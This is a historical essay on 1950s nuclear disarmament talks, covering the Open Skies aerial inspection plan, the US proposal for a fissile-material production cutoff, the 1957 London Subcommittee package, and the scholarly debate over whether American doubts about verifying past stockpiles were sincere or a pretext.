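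Víctor Belaúnde of Peru told the Assembly that some new kind of radar might locate hidden nuclear deposits within years, or perhaps months. He expected the veto and the inspectors' legal powers to cause more trouble than detection. But there was not much reason to expect such a radar, because a shielded uranium weapon emits so little radiation.

Menon denied that the difficulties were new, since nobody had ever known how to find a concealed bomb. That was true of a single bomb, but by 1955 a 5 per cent error could hide more weapons than the whole American stockpile had held in 1946. Menon feared that the Assembly was beginning to abandon disarmament by postponing it indefinitely, but said India would vote for the resolution as "an act of faith". Poland called the Western approach control without disarmament and said it would not stop the stockpiles growing. In the United Nations' *First Committee,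 807th Meeting* (1955), Mates of Yugoslavia took a middle position. He thought that aerial inspection was sensible in itself, and that the real dispute was whether it should come before disarmament or as part of it.

The vote of 56 to 7 on 16 December is a poor measure of support for aerial inspection, because the resolution's sponsors had added something to please nearly every delegation, including a mention of India's proposal to suspend nuclear tests. Lodge told Stassen that the additions had cluttered the text with "verbiage" but were harmless and had won many votes. He also warned him about the number of ground observers, which Stassen's latest study put at 20,000 to 30,000, far more than Lodge had expected. Some delegations had praised the combined plan because it seemed to intrude less on sovereignty than earlier schemes.

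### What came of aerial inspection

The two governments never carried out the exchange. In October 1956 Eisenhower wrote to Bulganin that the Soviet Union had rejected Open Skies. The following month the Soviet government accepted aerial photography in a zone extending 800 kilometres on either side of the dividing line in Europe. A speaker in a later United Nations debate thought the two sides might come closer together on joint aerial inspection of a specified area, combined with ground control. The governments could not agree on which areas to include.

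The United States meanwhile began taking the photographs without permission. Its U-2 spy planes flew over the Soviet Union from July 1956 until Soviet air defences shot one down in May 1960, and their pictures helped show that the Soviet bomber fleet was much smaller than American officials had feared. American satellites took over in August 1960. A November 1957 draft letter for Eisenhower, in the CIA's files, had already cited his Geneva proposal as a reason not to protest if Soviet satellites observed the United States.

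In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to interfere with the satellites each used to check compliance with arms agreements. The agreements they signed that year limited missile launchers, which satellites could count, but did not require either government to say how many warheads or how much plutonium it had. An Open Skies treaty, which NATO members and former Warsaw Pact countries signed in 1992, finally allowed inspection flights with the host country's personnel on board. The United States left it in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

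## Stopping future production while leaving existing stocks, 1956–1957

Inspection flights might have warned each side of an attack, but both would have kept making bombs. The United States therefore also proposed a cutoff, an end to the production of fissile material for weapons. Stassen had already included one in the freeze he drafted in May 1955. Over the next two years, the cutoff became the main American proposal for limiting nuclear weapons themselves, and by August 1957 the Western governments would not suspend nuclear tests for long without it.

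### What a cutoff would fix

Inspectors who want to know what a plant made in 1948 depend on logs that somebody else kept, but if they arrive on the first day of a cutoff, they can measure what the plant holds and everything that goes in or out afterwards. Suppose a plant that separates plutonium holds 50 kilograms in January, receives 500 during the year and ships 480. It should hold 70 in December. If the inspectors find 68, the missing 2 kilograms are the inventory difference, the gap between the amount the plant should hold according to its books and the amount measured there. The material may be stuck in the pipes, but the inspectors know how much is missing and in which year it went missing.

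The doubt about earlier production remains, but it stops growing. Suppose the United States had stopped making fissile material at the end of 1956, and inspectors could account for past production to within 5 per cent. Using the declassified count of American weapons as a rough measure of production, they could have missed the following numbers:

| End of year | American stockpile without a cutoff | Weapons that could be hidden, no cutoff | Weapons that could be hidden, cutoff from the end of 1956 |
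|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 3,692 | 185 | 185 |
| 1958 | 7,345 | 367 | 185 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 932 | 185 |

With the cutoff, the number of weapons that could be hidden in 1960 would have been a fifth of what it actually was. The cutoff would not have helped anyone find the 185 weapons, and that would have become a problem again if the two countries had later tried to abolish all their weapons.

In practice the number could still have risen, because states wanted to keep some plants running for civil purposes. *We can't go on the way we are* (Burr, 2010), a collection of declassified documents, describes an early study of how to check a cutoff, which a committee under the Boston lawyer Charles Coolidge wrote in January 1960. The committee thought inspectors would have a poor chance of noticing a diversion of less than 1 per cent of a state's annual production. American plants were then making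 enough material for more than 7,000 weapons a year, so 1 per cent would have supplied about 70. At that rate a state could have diverted another 185 weapons' worth in under three years. The plants would probably have run at a lower rate under a cutoff, because civil demand was much smaller than military demand, but inspecting them would still have been a large task. The committee estimated that checking the Oak Ridge enrichment plant for a diversion of half a per cent would take nearly 370 people.

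Checking that a plant had shut down would have been much easier. In 1958 Philip Farley, a State Department official, suggested shutting plants down as an alternative and meeting civil needs with material from existing stocks or dismantled weapons. The Atomic Energy Commission objected that it would need most of its plants for peaceful work.

A cutoff also limits the amount of fissile material but not the number of weapons, so a country could still use better designs to make more bombs from the same material. This was a real possibility because American negotiators insisted on keeping the right to take old weapons apart and rebuild them.

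The most serious gap was that a country could run a secret plant, which inspectors at the known plants would not see. The Soviet government had warned of this in May 1955. In 1956 the size of enrichment plants made them somewhat harder to hide, but by 1960 Coolidge's committee was warning that the new centrifuges, which separate uranium by spinning it, would be easier to hide.

### Stassen's plan and the letter of 1 March 1956

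On 25 January 1956 Stassen testified to a Senate subcommittee on disarmament. According to the chronology ICAAD holds, he restated American policy and said the country lacked the equipment to detect every test explosion. The next day he presented the cutoff to the National Security Council. It would begin perhaps two years after the Soviet Union accepted Eisenhower's aerial plan, provided the Soviets had allowed inspection flights and what he called external nuclear inspection. Once the cutoff began, all new nuclear material would go to peaceful purposes.

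Treasury Secretary George Humphrey objected that nuclear weapons were the country's one great advantage, and he would not limit them while the Soviet Union could have as many soldiers as it liked. Admiral Radford worried that the United States would have trouble getting out of an agreement it had proposed. In Korea, he said, the allies had pressed Washington to keep to the letter of an armistice that the Communists were violating. According to the State Department's record, Eisenhower said the country was piling up weapons it knew would never make it safe, because it did not know what else to do. He did not approve Stassen's plan, but he let Stassen draft a speech, work on a letter to Bulganin and sound out the British a step at a time.

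The letter went out five weeks later. Eisenhower (1956) wrote in *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin, Chairman, Council of Ministers* that once air and ground inspection was working satisfactorily, the United States would agree that new fissile material should "no longer be used to increase the stockpiles of explosive weapons". He suggested combining this with his December 1953 proposal that states give some of their existing material to an international atomic agency. He acknowledged the Soviet warning about secret manufacture, but thought the two governments could overcome the difficulty if both made a genuine effort. He also said that both countries would keep large nuclear stocks in the early phases.

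The Atomic Energy Commission had sponsored the phrase about not increasing the stockpiles. That spring its staff noticed that Stassen's latest draft went further, committing all future production to peaceful purposes and adding transfers from past production. According to commission minutes in the ICAAD archive, Strauss wanted somebody to point this out to Stassen. The commission's wording, unlike Stassen's, arguably left room to make new material to replace old weapons, as long as the total did not rise.

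### Moscow leaves nuclear weapons out of its plan

The Subcommittee met again in London in March 1956. On 27 March the Soviet delegation presented a plan that dealt with conventional forces and left out the abolition of nuclear weapons, which Moscow had insisted on for ten years, usually as the first step. The plan also proposed ending hydrogen bomb tests independently of any other agreement.

Bobojon Gafurov, a deputy in the Supreme Soviet, gave the official explanation in July, published in the Foreign Languages Publishing House's *Materials of the Fifth Session of the U.S.S.R. Supreme Soviet* (1956). Since the Western governments had refused to ban nuclear weapons, he said, Moscow had decided to begin with conventional ones, hoping that an agreement would improve relations and make a nuclear ban possible later. He pointed out that British representatives had already suggested something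 similar. He also repeated the Soviet complaint that the West had abandoned its own ceilings on armed forces. The West was now offering a first-stage ceiling of 2.5 million for the United States and the Soviet Union, with lower figures to be negotiated later.

According to United Nations records, the British delegate told Gromyko that the Soviet concession, dropping nuclear disarmament altogether, did nothing to meet the Western position and ignored the "fourth country" problem, the danger that other states would follow the first three in building bombs. He noted that Moscow no longer linked conventional cuts to nuclear ones, as it had on 10 May 1955, and no longer made large-scale disarmament depend on settling political disputes first.

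Each side was now offering partial measures that suited it. The Soviet Union had cut its forces by 640,000 men in 1955 and announced in May 1956 that it would cut another 1.2 million within a year, so it was inviting others to match reductions it was making anyway. The United States wanted to stop the production of fissile material while it was far ahead. The session ended on 4 May without any agreement.

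Eisenhower worried about fourth countries too. At a White House meeting on 11 September, Radford objected to a cutoff because "we would have to revise all our war plans if we stopped atomic stockpiling". Eisenhower answered that some other way must be found. He thought that once nations had decided to build nuclear weapons, stopping them would be extremely difficult. According to Burr, the participants expected a cutoff to leave the United States with a "very substantial nuclear capability". On 21 November Eisenhower and his advisers adopted the cutoff as American policy, to take effect one month after a satisfactory inspection system was working.

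The problem of accounting for past production soon returned. In a draft position paper that December, the diplomat Edmund Gullion listed among the unresolved questions whether a cutoff would require states to disclose their past stocks or let inspectors verify them. Under the proposal the United States presented to the General Assembly in January 1957, once inspectors had new production under control, they would establish how much states had made before, so that governments could decide how much to hand over. This assumed that inspectors could determine past production, although the American delegation had told the Subcommittee in March 1955 that this was in doubt.

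### The terms offered in London

The Subcommittee's last round ran from 18 March to 6 September 1957. The Soviet delegation opened with another comprehensive programme but on 30 April proposed partial measures instead. A British delegate later told the United Nations that all five governments had agreed to concentrate on partial disarmament because experience had shown that they could not agree on a comprehensive plan. In informal talks, the Soviet negotiators also stopped demanding an immediate ban on nuclear weapons.

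Stassen returned to Washington at Easter to report. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State* (1957), he said the Russians, the British and the French had all noticed the same loophole, which would let states keep making new weapons after the cutoff from fissile material produced before it. Strauss answered that this was hardly a problem, because American material went straight from the plants into weapons and there was no excess. But he was reluctant to let Stassen tell the Russians so, in case they deduced something secret.

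Stassen told the National Security Council in May 1957 that the Soviet Union was very worried that an international agency might take over its atomic industry. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 324th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957) records that he believed the Soviet Union would still accept a cutoff if a partial suspension of tests accompanied it.

Eisenhower settled the American terms at a meeting on 25 May. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From the Delegation to the Subcommittee*, material not already inside weapons would go to civil use, which closed most of the loophole. The United States would keep the right to rebuild existing weapons. Stassen, in *Informal Memorandum From the Chairman of the Delegation to the Subcommittee*, then gave his Soviet counterpart, Valerian Zorin, a somewhat different version. He promised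 a comparatively simple inspection system at the places where states made and used fissile material, and at stockpiles of material made after the cutoff. He did not ask to inspect the old stocks. The four Western governments tabled their joint package on 29 August. The main terms were these:

| | Terms approved in Washington | Stassen's paper for Zorin | Western package of 29 August |
|---|---|---|---|
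| Inspection ready | July 1959 or later | 1 March 1959 | No date; experts would report progress within ten months of the treaty taking effect |
| Cutoff begins | One month later | One month later, or as soon as possible after that | One month after the control board certifies the inspection system |
| Transfers from existing stocks | 55% American, 45% Soviet; any British share extra | After the British share, 50% each, or 53% American and 47% Soviet | Ratios to be fixed by agreement |
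| Test suspension | 12 months | 10 months, after which the control board could extend it or limit tests | 12 months, and another 12 if work on inspection was going well |

The transfers were a way of reducing existing stocks without counting them. In Stassen's example, the United States would contribute 106 kilograms and the Soviet Union 94 to a transfer of 200 kilograms in 1960. Inspectors could weigh the Soviet Union's 94 kilograms on delivery without knowing how much it had kept. If the treaty had asked for 10 per cent of each country's stock, they would have had to establish the total first. Stassen made this argument openly about conventional arms, where Moscow wanted a 15 per cent cut. He said the United States did not know how many weapons the Soviet Union had, so it could not know how many a 15 per cent cut would remove, and he asked for lists of specific weapons instead.

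The August package, whose text Lay (1957) circulated in Washington that December in *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, covered much more than fissile material. American and Soviet forces would fall to 2.5 million men each in the first year. Parties would promise not to use nuclear weapons except in self-defence, and inspection zones would guard against surprise attack. All five governments on the Subcommittee would have to approve the control board's important decisions. If certifying the inspection system counted as an important decision, any one of them could have held up the cutoff indefinitely. But a party could resume testing after 24 months if the cutoff had not begun, so a government that wanted tests to stop would have had a reason to avoid delay.

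The final clause made all the provisions "inseparable", so a government that wanted only the test suspension also had to accept the cutoff and the inspection zones.

### Why Moscow refused

The Soviet government gave its main objections two days before the package appeared, in reply to an American statement of 21 August that outlined the terms on testing. Zorin, that day's chairman, read them out. According to the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Fifty-First Meeting* (1957), he asked what a cutoff would achieve if the United States went on making bombs from the material it already had. He noted that Dulles had recently refused to give up using existing stocks for weapons. The Soviet government held that a cutoff would reduce the danger of nuclear war only if states also banned nuclear weapons and destroyed their stockpiles.

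This was partly unfair. If Strauss was right that the United States had almost no spare material, it could not have kept making bombs as before for long. But Moscow had only Washington's word for that, and inspectors could not have checked it. The Western governments had also kept the right to rebuild old weapons, and the August package lacked the clause about handing over material outside weapons.

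The Soviet position in 1957 also had an obvious reason that Zorin did not state, that a cutoff would have left the Soviet Union permanently behind. Semyon Tsarapkin, the chief Soviet negotiator at Geneva, frankly asked in 1964 why his government should accept a cutoff after the Americans had been producing for five years longer.

The transfers could have increased the American advantage, which Christian Herter, who followed Dulles as secretary of state, put at ten to one in 1960. If the United States had 10,000 kilograms of fissile material and the Soviet Union had 1,000, a joint transfer of 1,000 kilograms at the approved ratio of 55 to 45 would take 5.5 per cent of the American stock and 45 per cent of the Soviet stock. The American advantage would then be about seventeen to one.

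Moscow could not easily complain about this, because a speaker in the Supreme Soviet had claimed in February 1955 that the Soviet Union was level with or ahead of the United States in hydrogen weapons. Stassen quoted the claim in his paper for Zorin. *Memorandum of Conversation Between Stassen and John Foster Dulles* records that Dulles privately conceded, after the talks had failed, that the 55–45 formula was "probably somewhat weighted in our favour". He thought it was a fair opening position and did not expect the Russians to take it as final.

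Moscow wanted to agree on the test ban separately and first. It argued that only three countries were testing, so only three had to agree, and that a ban would need no cumbersome machinery. Estimates from the time suggest that a ban would at least have needed less machinery than a cutoff. Stassen later estimated that a test suspension would need eight to twelve monitoring stations in the Soviet Union, a similar number in the United States, and others elsewhere. Coolidge's committee cited a study estimating that a worldwide system for checking a cutoff would need a staff of 13,000 by 1968.

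The two sides had come quite close on testing. In June the Soviet Union accepted monitoring stations on its territory and proposed a suspension of two or three years. On 21 August Eisenhower (1957), in *Statement by the President After Authorizing Inclusion of Nuclear Test Suspension*, offered up to two years, on condition that a permanent production cutoff began within that time. Zorin replied that the United States needed at least the first twelve months to prepare its next series of tests anyway, and that the conditions made the second twelve unlikely. The American government linked the two measures because a test suspension by itself would let both countries keep adding to their stocks. But this made the test suspension, which was the easiest measure to check, depend on a production cutoff that Moscow had good reason to refuse.

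### Opposition in Washington and London

Strauss, like Radford, opposed the plan. He objected mainly to the test suspension that came with the cutoff. He feared that scientists would drift away from the American laboratories, while Soviet scientists, who would not be free to leave, could overtake them by breaking the agreement. He also doubted that the plan would stop fourth countries from getting the bomb, because France or others could build a simple one without testing it. Stassen later reported that leading American atomic scientists thought they could hold their laboratories together for two years if the government explained that this was in the national interest.

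The military repeated its case when Eisenhower revived the cutoff in 1960. Thomas Gates, the secretary of defense, and General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wanted more material for air defence and anti-missile weapons. They also feared that world opinion would force the United States to stop making tritium for thermonuclear weapons. Half of any tritium stock decays in about twelve years, so a state that stops making it gradually weakens its arsenal. Eisenhower overruled them, arguing that the Soviet Union would lose its tritium as well and that inspection would give Americans access throughout Soviet territory. A year later the Joint Chiefs concluded that a cutoff "would not be disadvantageous", provided that it excluded tritium and came with effective inspection and a test ban.

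Britain had a smaller stock than either of the other two and more to lose from stopping early. When the State Department consulted British officials in April 1958, they said that even a temporary shutdown of nuclear plants could ruin the economy, because the country badly needed electricity. A month later they said they could accept a cutoff if the United States supplied the material to finish the British weapons programme. Burr thinks the weapons were the more fundamental concern.

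### The end of the Subcommittee

The Soviet delegation rejected the August package. Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador in Moscow, cabled on 3 September that the Soviet leaders thought it heavily favoured the West, so Washington should not expect them to accept it. He added that a refusal would not be a fair test of whether they wanted an agreement. On 6 September the delegates argued over when to meet again. According to the United Nations record, a Western delegate proposed 1 October to give governments time to study each other's papers.

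They never met again. Britain and 23 other governments asked the General Assembly to endorse the package, according to Hansard (1957), and it did so in November by 56 votes to 9. An Indian resolution to suspend nuclear tests under inspection failed in a key vote, with 24 in favour, 34 against and 20 abstaining. By then the Soviet Union had announced that it would no longer take part in the Disarmament Commission or its Subcommittee. Four of the Subcommittee's five members belonged to NATO, and the Soviet Union wanted a commission of all UN members. The Assembly added fourteen states to the existing commission, but the Soviet Union said this was not enough and stayed away.

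Stassen then tried to separate the measures. In a paper for the Council's meeting of 6 January 1958, he noted that many governments had criticised the inseparability clause. He proposed to begin with a two-year test suspension, smaller inspection zones and a control organisation, and to leave the cutoff for later negotiations. Dulles thought that postponing the cutoff would mean abandoning it in practice, and Stassen left the government in February. Even so, the three nuclear powers stopped testing that autumn without a treaty or a cutoff.

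### The cutoff since then

The United States kept proposing a cutoff through the 1960s, and in 1964 it published its first specific plan for inspecting one. The Soviet Union refused while it was behind. As it caught up, American interest faded, and Glenn Seaborg, then head of the Atomic Energy Commission, later wrote that the idea had become "less advantageous, if advantageous at all". The largest producers eventually stopped without a treaty. The United States ended plutonium production in 1988, mainly for environmental reasons, and announced in 1992 that it would make no more fissile material for weapons. Britain, France, Russia and China announced or began their own halts during the 1990s. In 1995 the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva that works by consensus, set up a committee to discuss a treaty, but its members have still not negotiated one.

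The dispute is mainly about existing stocks. Pakistan has blocked negotiations since 2009 because a treaty that stopped only new production would leave it with less material than India, much as the cutoff of 1957 would have left the Soviet Union behind the United States. Most nuclear-armed states want the treaty to cover only future production, while many states without nuclear weapons want it to cover some older material as well. In 2008 the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, proposed a compromise. States would declare civil stocks, material they no longer needed for weapons and uranium set aside for uses such as submarine fuel, and place them under inspection, but material in weapons would be excluded. If a treaty limited that material too, inspectors would have to establish how much each state had made, a task that a cutoff had allowed governments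 to avoid.

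## Whether the verification doubts were genuine or a pretext

A cutoff in fissile material production let governments avoid asking how much their rivals already had. In 1955 the American government had said that nobody could fully answer that question, and had then stopped supporting its own plan to abolish nuclear weapons. Some historians think officials gave up on elimination because inspectors could not verify it. Others think officials wanted to keep the weapons and used the accounting problem as a respectable excuse.

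### The case for pretext

Philip Noel-Baker, the Labour member who had asked Lloyd in 1954 whether abolition was practicable, was an early critic. In *The Arms Race* (1958), he drew on the Subcommittee's verbatim records and described 10 May 1955 as a hopeful moment that the West had let pass. In his account, the Western governments pressed their terms on Moscow, Moscow accepted most of them, and the Americans then backed away. Alva Myrdal, who led Sweden's delegation at the Geneva disarmament talks in the 1960s, accused both superpowers in *The Game of Disarmament* (1976) of habitually attaching conditions that the other was sure to refuse, so that each could look willing to disarm without having to do it.

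Noel-Baker had no access to the secret American papers, but Evangelista (1990) used many of them in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*. One was a June 1955 memorandum in which Defense Secretary Charles Wilson backed the Joint Chiefs against Stassen. In 1982 the Reagan administration had refused to release much of it, and Evangelista obtained the full text only in July 1989. He concluded that the two governments had nearly settled the main terms by May 1955, and that the talks failed because the United States did not want a treaty.

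Evangelista put this in the language of game theory. Suppose that two governments each choose whether to disarm or keep their weapons, and that each ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). E-IR, a website on international relations, describes three games that might fit disarmament:

| Outcome for one government | Prisoner's Dilemma | Deadlock | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| It keeps its weapons and the other disarms | 4 | 4 | 3 |
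| Both disarm | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Both keep their weapons | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| It disarms and the other keeps its weapons | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a government does better by keeping its weapons whatever the other does. It scores 4 rather than 3 if the other disarms, and 2 rather than 1 if the other stays armed. Both therefore stay armed, although each would prefer that both disarm. Inspection can help, because a government that expects to be caught has less to gain from cheating. Reciprocity can also help, and the political scientist Robert Axelrod recommended Tit-for-Tat, a strategy in which a player co-operates first and then copies the other's last move.

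In a Stag Hunt, each government most wants both to disarm and holds back only because it fears disarming alone. In Deadlock, both stay armed because they prefer that to disarming together. Inspectors and patient reciprocity cannot then produce an agreement, because there is none that both want. The same is true if only one government has Deadlock preferences, and Evangelista thought the United States had them in 1955.

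Evangelista also used the 1955 talks to challenge a more hopeful theory. The psychologist Charles Osgood had proposed that one side could break a cycle of suspicion with a series of conciliatory gestures, inviting the other to respond. Larson (1987), in *Crisis prevention and the Austrian State Treaty*, drew on Osgood's work to explain how the Soviet Union and the West came to agree in May 1955 to leave Austria. Evangelista doubted that individual leaders' mistrust was the main obstacle to disarmament. He gave more weight to coalitions inside each government that wanted to go on arming. A theory that treats a state as a single player leaves out these coalitions.

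Even if the game was Deadlock, the doubts may not have been a pretext, because a government with honest doubts about inspection can end up with the same preferences. If we treat the ranks in the Prisoner's Dilemma column as quantities, a government values genuine mutual disarmament at 3 and a world in which both sides are armed at 2. Let p be the chance that its rival has secretly kept some bombs. If disarming alone is a disaster worth −10, signing the treaty is worth 3(1 − p) − 10p, or 3 − 13p, which exceeds 2 only if p is below one in thirteen. A government that thinks the chance is one in ten will refuse to sign, although it would gladly abolish nuclear weapons if it could be sure its rival had done so too.

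The American papers show that most officials did not want the treaty on offer. A historian who calls their doubts about verification a pretext also has to show that the officials would have refused a treaty that inspectors could fully check.

### The case for sincerity

Officials doubted that stockpiles could be verified long before it was convenient to do so. Oppenheimer's panel discussed the problem in 1952, and the American delegation raised it in London in March 1955, before the Soviet proposal of 10 May. Bloomfield and colleagues write that the West had been insisting for years that a state could hide nuclear stocks. The doubt also had a sound technical basis, since even a 5 per cent error would by then have amounted to more than a hundred American weapons.

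The Soviet government also conceded much of the argument, though its admission was more about secret manufacture than past production. Bulganin left the statement on clandestine weapons out of the shorter version of the plan he presented at Geneva in July. But two weeks later he told the Supreme Soviet that a large country could easily hide things from aerial cameras, so he had hardly changed his mind.

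The doubt would also have been a poor excuse. Since 1946 the United States had argued that disarmament would be possible if the Soviet Union let inspectors in. By saying that inspectors could not find all the old material even with free access, the Americans weakened their best argument, and Menon soon used the point against them at the United Nations. If Washington had only wanted a reason to refuse, it could have cited the Soviet terms, which would have confined inspectors to listed sites and left violations to a Security Council where Moscow had a veto. The Western governments could have kept sponsoring their own plan and blamed Moscow for those clauses.

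A sceptic can answer that those objections were not safe pretexts, because Moscow might have given way on them too, as it had just done on troop numbers. But Moscow could do nothing about the meter readings of 1944, so the accounting problem would have been ideal for a government that wanted an objection no concession could meet. The problem's awkwardness is therefore evidence of sincerity only if American officials expected Moscow to keep refusing inspection, as most of them apparently did.

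### Whether a settlement was ever near

Noel-Baker and Evangelista assume that the two sides had come close to a settlement. Historians who have read the British files alongside the American ones disagree, arguing that no settlement was within reach because the Western governments were unwilling to commit to any real disarmament in 1954–55. British officials drew up a "tactical plan" for the London talks in January 1955, and the concessions their government offered that spring were meant largely to test whether Moscow was sincere.

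The description reflects badly on the British, though perhaps less than it seems to, because a government may test another's sincerity in the hope that it will pass. But Moscow came a long way towards passing the test on 10 May, and the Western delegations adjourned the talks eight days later.

West German rearmament gave Western governments a reason for caution that was separate from the problem of accounting for plutonium. The French National Assembly had approved the plan for a West German army only narrowly, on 30 December 1954. NATO planned for about 500,000 German soldiers, but the first volunteers did not report until November 1955, so a disarmament treaty signed that summer would have capped or halted the army before it was built. In January 1955, a British cabinet committee was already examining how general disarmament would affect German rearmament. At Geneva, Bulganin proposed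 a limit of 150,000 to 200,000 men for smaller powers, which would have cut the planned German force by more than half. Bloomfield and colleagues think the aim of rearming West Germany sharply restricted Washington's flexibility with Moscow.

David Tal, a historian of American disarmament policy, finds a more general reluctance. According to the publisher's summary of his book *The American Nuclear Disarmament Dilemma* (2008), political pressure forced leaders on all sides to negotiate, although they thought success would harm their countries. In an earlier article, *Eisenhower's disarmament dilemma*, Tal argues that Eisenhower saw nuclear weapons as the best guarantee against another world war. By this account, Eisenhower thought the danger came from the Soviet system itself and that the West would need the weapons until that system changed.

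Tal's account is hard to square with Eisenhower's remark to the National Security Council in February 1955 that he would still give up nuclear weapons if anybody could make the ban hold. He was speaking in private and had little reason to pretend. Both may be true, since Eisenhower could have preferred a world without nuclear weapons, thought it unobtainable while the Soviet Union stayed closed, and regarded his own arsenal as the safest alternative. But he risked nothing by saying he would give up the weapons on a condition nobody could meet, and his later decisions fit Tal's account at least as well.

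Tal's *The Secretary of State versus the Secretary of Peace* (2006) also describes a split within the administration between Dulles, who took an "all or nothing" approach to disarmament and saw Open Skies mainly as propaganda, and Stassen, who wanted to make progress through negotiation and compromise. Someone who insists on complete disarmament but believes it can't be verified will end up with no agreement, even if they are sincere on both points. Dulles forced Stassen out in 1958, but American policy then moved toward Stassen's approach. Tal's *From the Open Skies proposal of 1955 to the Norstad Plan 1960* describes Eisenhower as becoming willing to make concessions so that Moscow could accept smaller agreements.

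Nogee had put the third view briefly in 1960, writing that the two sides were mostly seeking "disarmament of each other". He and Tal agree with Evangelista that Washington did not want the 1955 treaty, but differ from him over how much the treaty texts of that May were worth. Two governments can agree on most of a text while each counts on the other to reject the rest.

### What Moscow wanted

The best direct evidence on Soviet motives comes from a closed meeting of the Communist Party's Central Committee on 12 July 1955, six days before the Geneva summit. Khrushchev (1955), in *Central Committee Plenum of the CPSU Ninth Session*, explained why the leadership had dropped its old demand that every state cut its forces by a third. He said the cut would have left four million Soviet soldiers facing two million Americans, that nobody would accept this, and that "we will look like opponents of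 disarmament". The leadership had therefore decided to take the initiative and "knock all of the trumps out of the hands of the imperialists" with an offer that took account of each country's territory and population.

Khrushchev did not name the proposal of 10 May, but the change he described matches it. His remarks sound like propaganda planning, but he judged the old proposal by whether the other side could seriously discuss it, and he wanted one that it could. He was also attacking Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, before an audience that would decide which of them had been right. He complained that the leadership had told Molotov to send Malik the new instructions and that Molotov had sent different ones. The leadership gave Molotov a warning for this. If the proposal had been an empty gesture, Molotov would have had less reason to obstruct it, though he may just have disliked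 the concession. Khrushchev did not mention inspectors or hidden bombs in this passage, so the speech cannot show what he would have accepted on either.

Khrushchev spoke at greater length about Austria. On 15 May, five days after the disarmament proposal, the Soviet Union had signed a treaty to withdraw its occupation troops in return for Austrian neutrality. Khrushchev recalled asking Molotov whether he was for or against war. If Molotov was for war, the army should stay in Vienna, which made a good beachhead, and if he was against it, the army should leave. By withdrawing, the leadership gave up something of military value, which makes it harder to dismiss everything it offered that month as insincere. But Khrushchev also thought settling Austria earlier might have changed the outcome of the agreements to rearm West Germany, and a listener called out that "the Paris agreement wouldn't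 have come about". Soviet leaders evidently hoped that conciliation would weaken the Western alliance.

Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that Moscow saw comprehensive disarmament as a vital interest. It was expanding its missile programme, and the staff of Soviet research institutes grew by 23 per cent between July 1955 and December 1956. It was also bluffing about its operational bomber force, which consisted mainly of some 700 ageing copies of an American propeller aircraft. Before and during an air show on 3 July, it probably flew every modern bomber it could. Inspectors with free access to airfields would have exposed the bluff at once. Bloomfield and colleagues infer that the Soviet leaders did not expect Western inspectors to arrive soon.

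On the other hand, they think the new leaders probably did want to "do something" about the arms problem by negotiating seriously on particular measures. A few years later, in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Herter to President Eisenhower*, Herter passed on Ambassador Llewellyn Thompson's view that there was a "genuine possibility" Khrushchev would accept total disarmament with full inspection. Herter himself called it a possibility and not a probability. Thompson's view is weak evidence about 1955, but he was the American official best placed to observe Khrushchev.

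### Timing

The American doubt about verification appears in the minutes of 1952, more than two years before Vyshinsky accepted the Anglo-French plan. This suggests that the Americans did not invent it to escape an unwelcome Soviet concession.

Washington acted on the doubt only later. It sponsored the elimination of nuclear weapons through the spring of 1955, while Moscow was still resisting the Western terms, and placed its reservation on the plan only after Moscow had accepted many of those terms. This fits the view that supporting an aim nobody could verify was harmless as long as the other side kept refusing it.

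Evangelista's critics could fairly say, however, that what looks like bad faith was partly a delegation defending one policy while officials in Washington wrote another. The American policy review was under way long before the Soviet proposal of 10 May. Stassen delivered his three-volume report only 16 days later, so he must have settled much of it beforehand. Bloomfield and colleagues remark that the American negotiators were making offers in March and April that their government probably could not have honoured. The Soviet proposal made the change of policy urgent, since the Americans might otherwise have had to sign.

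### The secret papers

Officials were less confident about inspection in private than in public, as Loper and Strauss had shown in January 1955. If the doubt had been a pretext, they should have been more confident in private. In the papers released so far, no senior official appears to say that inspectors could have accounted for past production.

The same officials also had other reasons for refusing. In May 1954, a year before the Soviet concessions, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1954) expected, based on past Soviet conduct and the state of the world, that any agreement they could get with Moscow would be "to the serious disadvantage of the security interests of the United States". Because their argument was about trust, a better way of measuring plutonium would not have changed it much.

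Dulles's note of his dinner with Stassen on 30 December 1955 is the document hardest to reconcile with American sincerity. Stassen said his group no longer thought substantial disarmament was in the American interest because the Soviet Union could "reverse the field" faster, meaning that it could rearm more quickly after both had disarmed. That reason had nothing to do with finding hidden bombs. Some people who spoke to Oppenheimer's panel in 1952 had expected the United States to rearm faster because of its industry. Dulles replied that, if Stassen was right, the government would soon have to stop "pretending that we were for reduction of armament" and stop using "various excuses" to put the question off.

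Dulles did not say which excuses he meant, and the conversation was about reducing arms in general, so his remark does not prove that the doubts about verification were a pretext. He was also objecting to the pretence. Four weeks later he was still telling the Council that the United States needed a more honest programme, while agreeing that inspectors could not find hidden bombs. The note does show that the secretary of state thought his government's public position was insincere, and that the government's chief disarmament planner would have opposed deep cuts even if the stockpiles could be perfectly accounted for.

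The record is also incomplete. When Evangelista wrote, the government was still withholding part of what Eisenhower said at the Council meeting of 30 June 1955. Historians have access to far fewer Soviet papers.

### The response to better inspection offers

If a government refuses to agree only because it doubts inspection, it should become more willing as inspection improves. This test of whether the doubts are genuine is of little use for nuclear elimination. Even if Moscow had opened every factory, inspectors could not have recovered records that nobody had kept, so a government with genuine doubts would have kept refusing, as would one using them as a pretext.

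Conventional forces are a better test of whether the doubts were genuine, because inspectors can count soldiers without knowing how much plutonium a plant has produced. The Soviet plan of March 1956 left out nuclear disarmament. It named the places inspectors could enter, including military units, arms depots, bases and conventional arms factories, and put the control organ in place a month before the first cuts, whereas in 1955 Moscow had wanted inspectors to arrive only as each stage began. On 12 July Gromyko also appeared to accept the new Western ceiling of 2.5 million men as a first step towards the old one, although by then he had put it back into a wider programme that included destroying nuclear stocks. This was the second time in 14 months that Moscow had taken up a Western figure, and no agreement followed either time.

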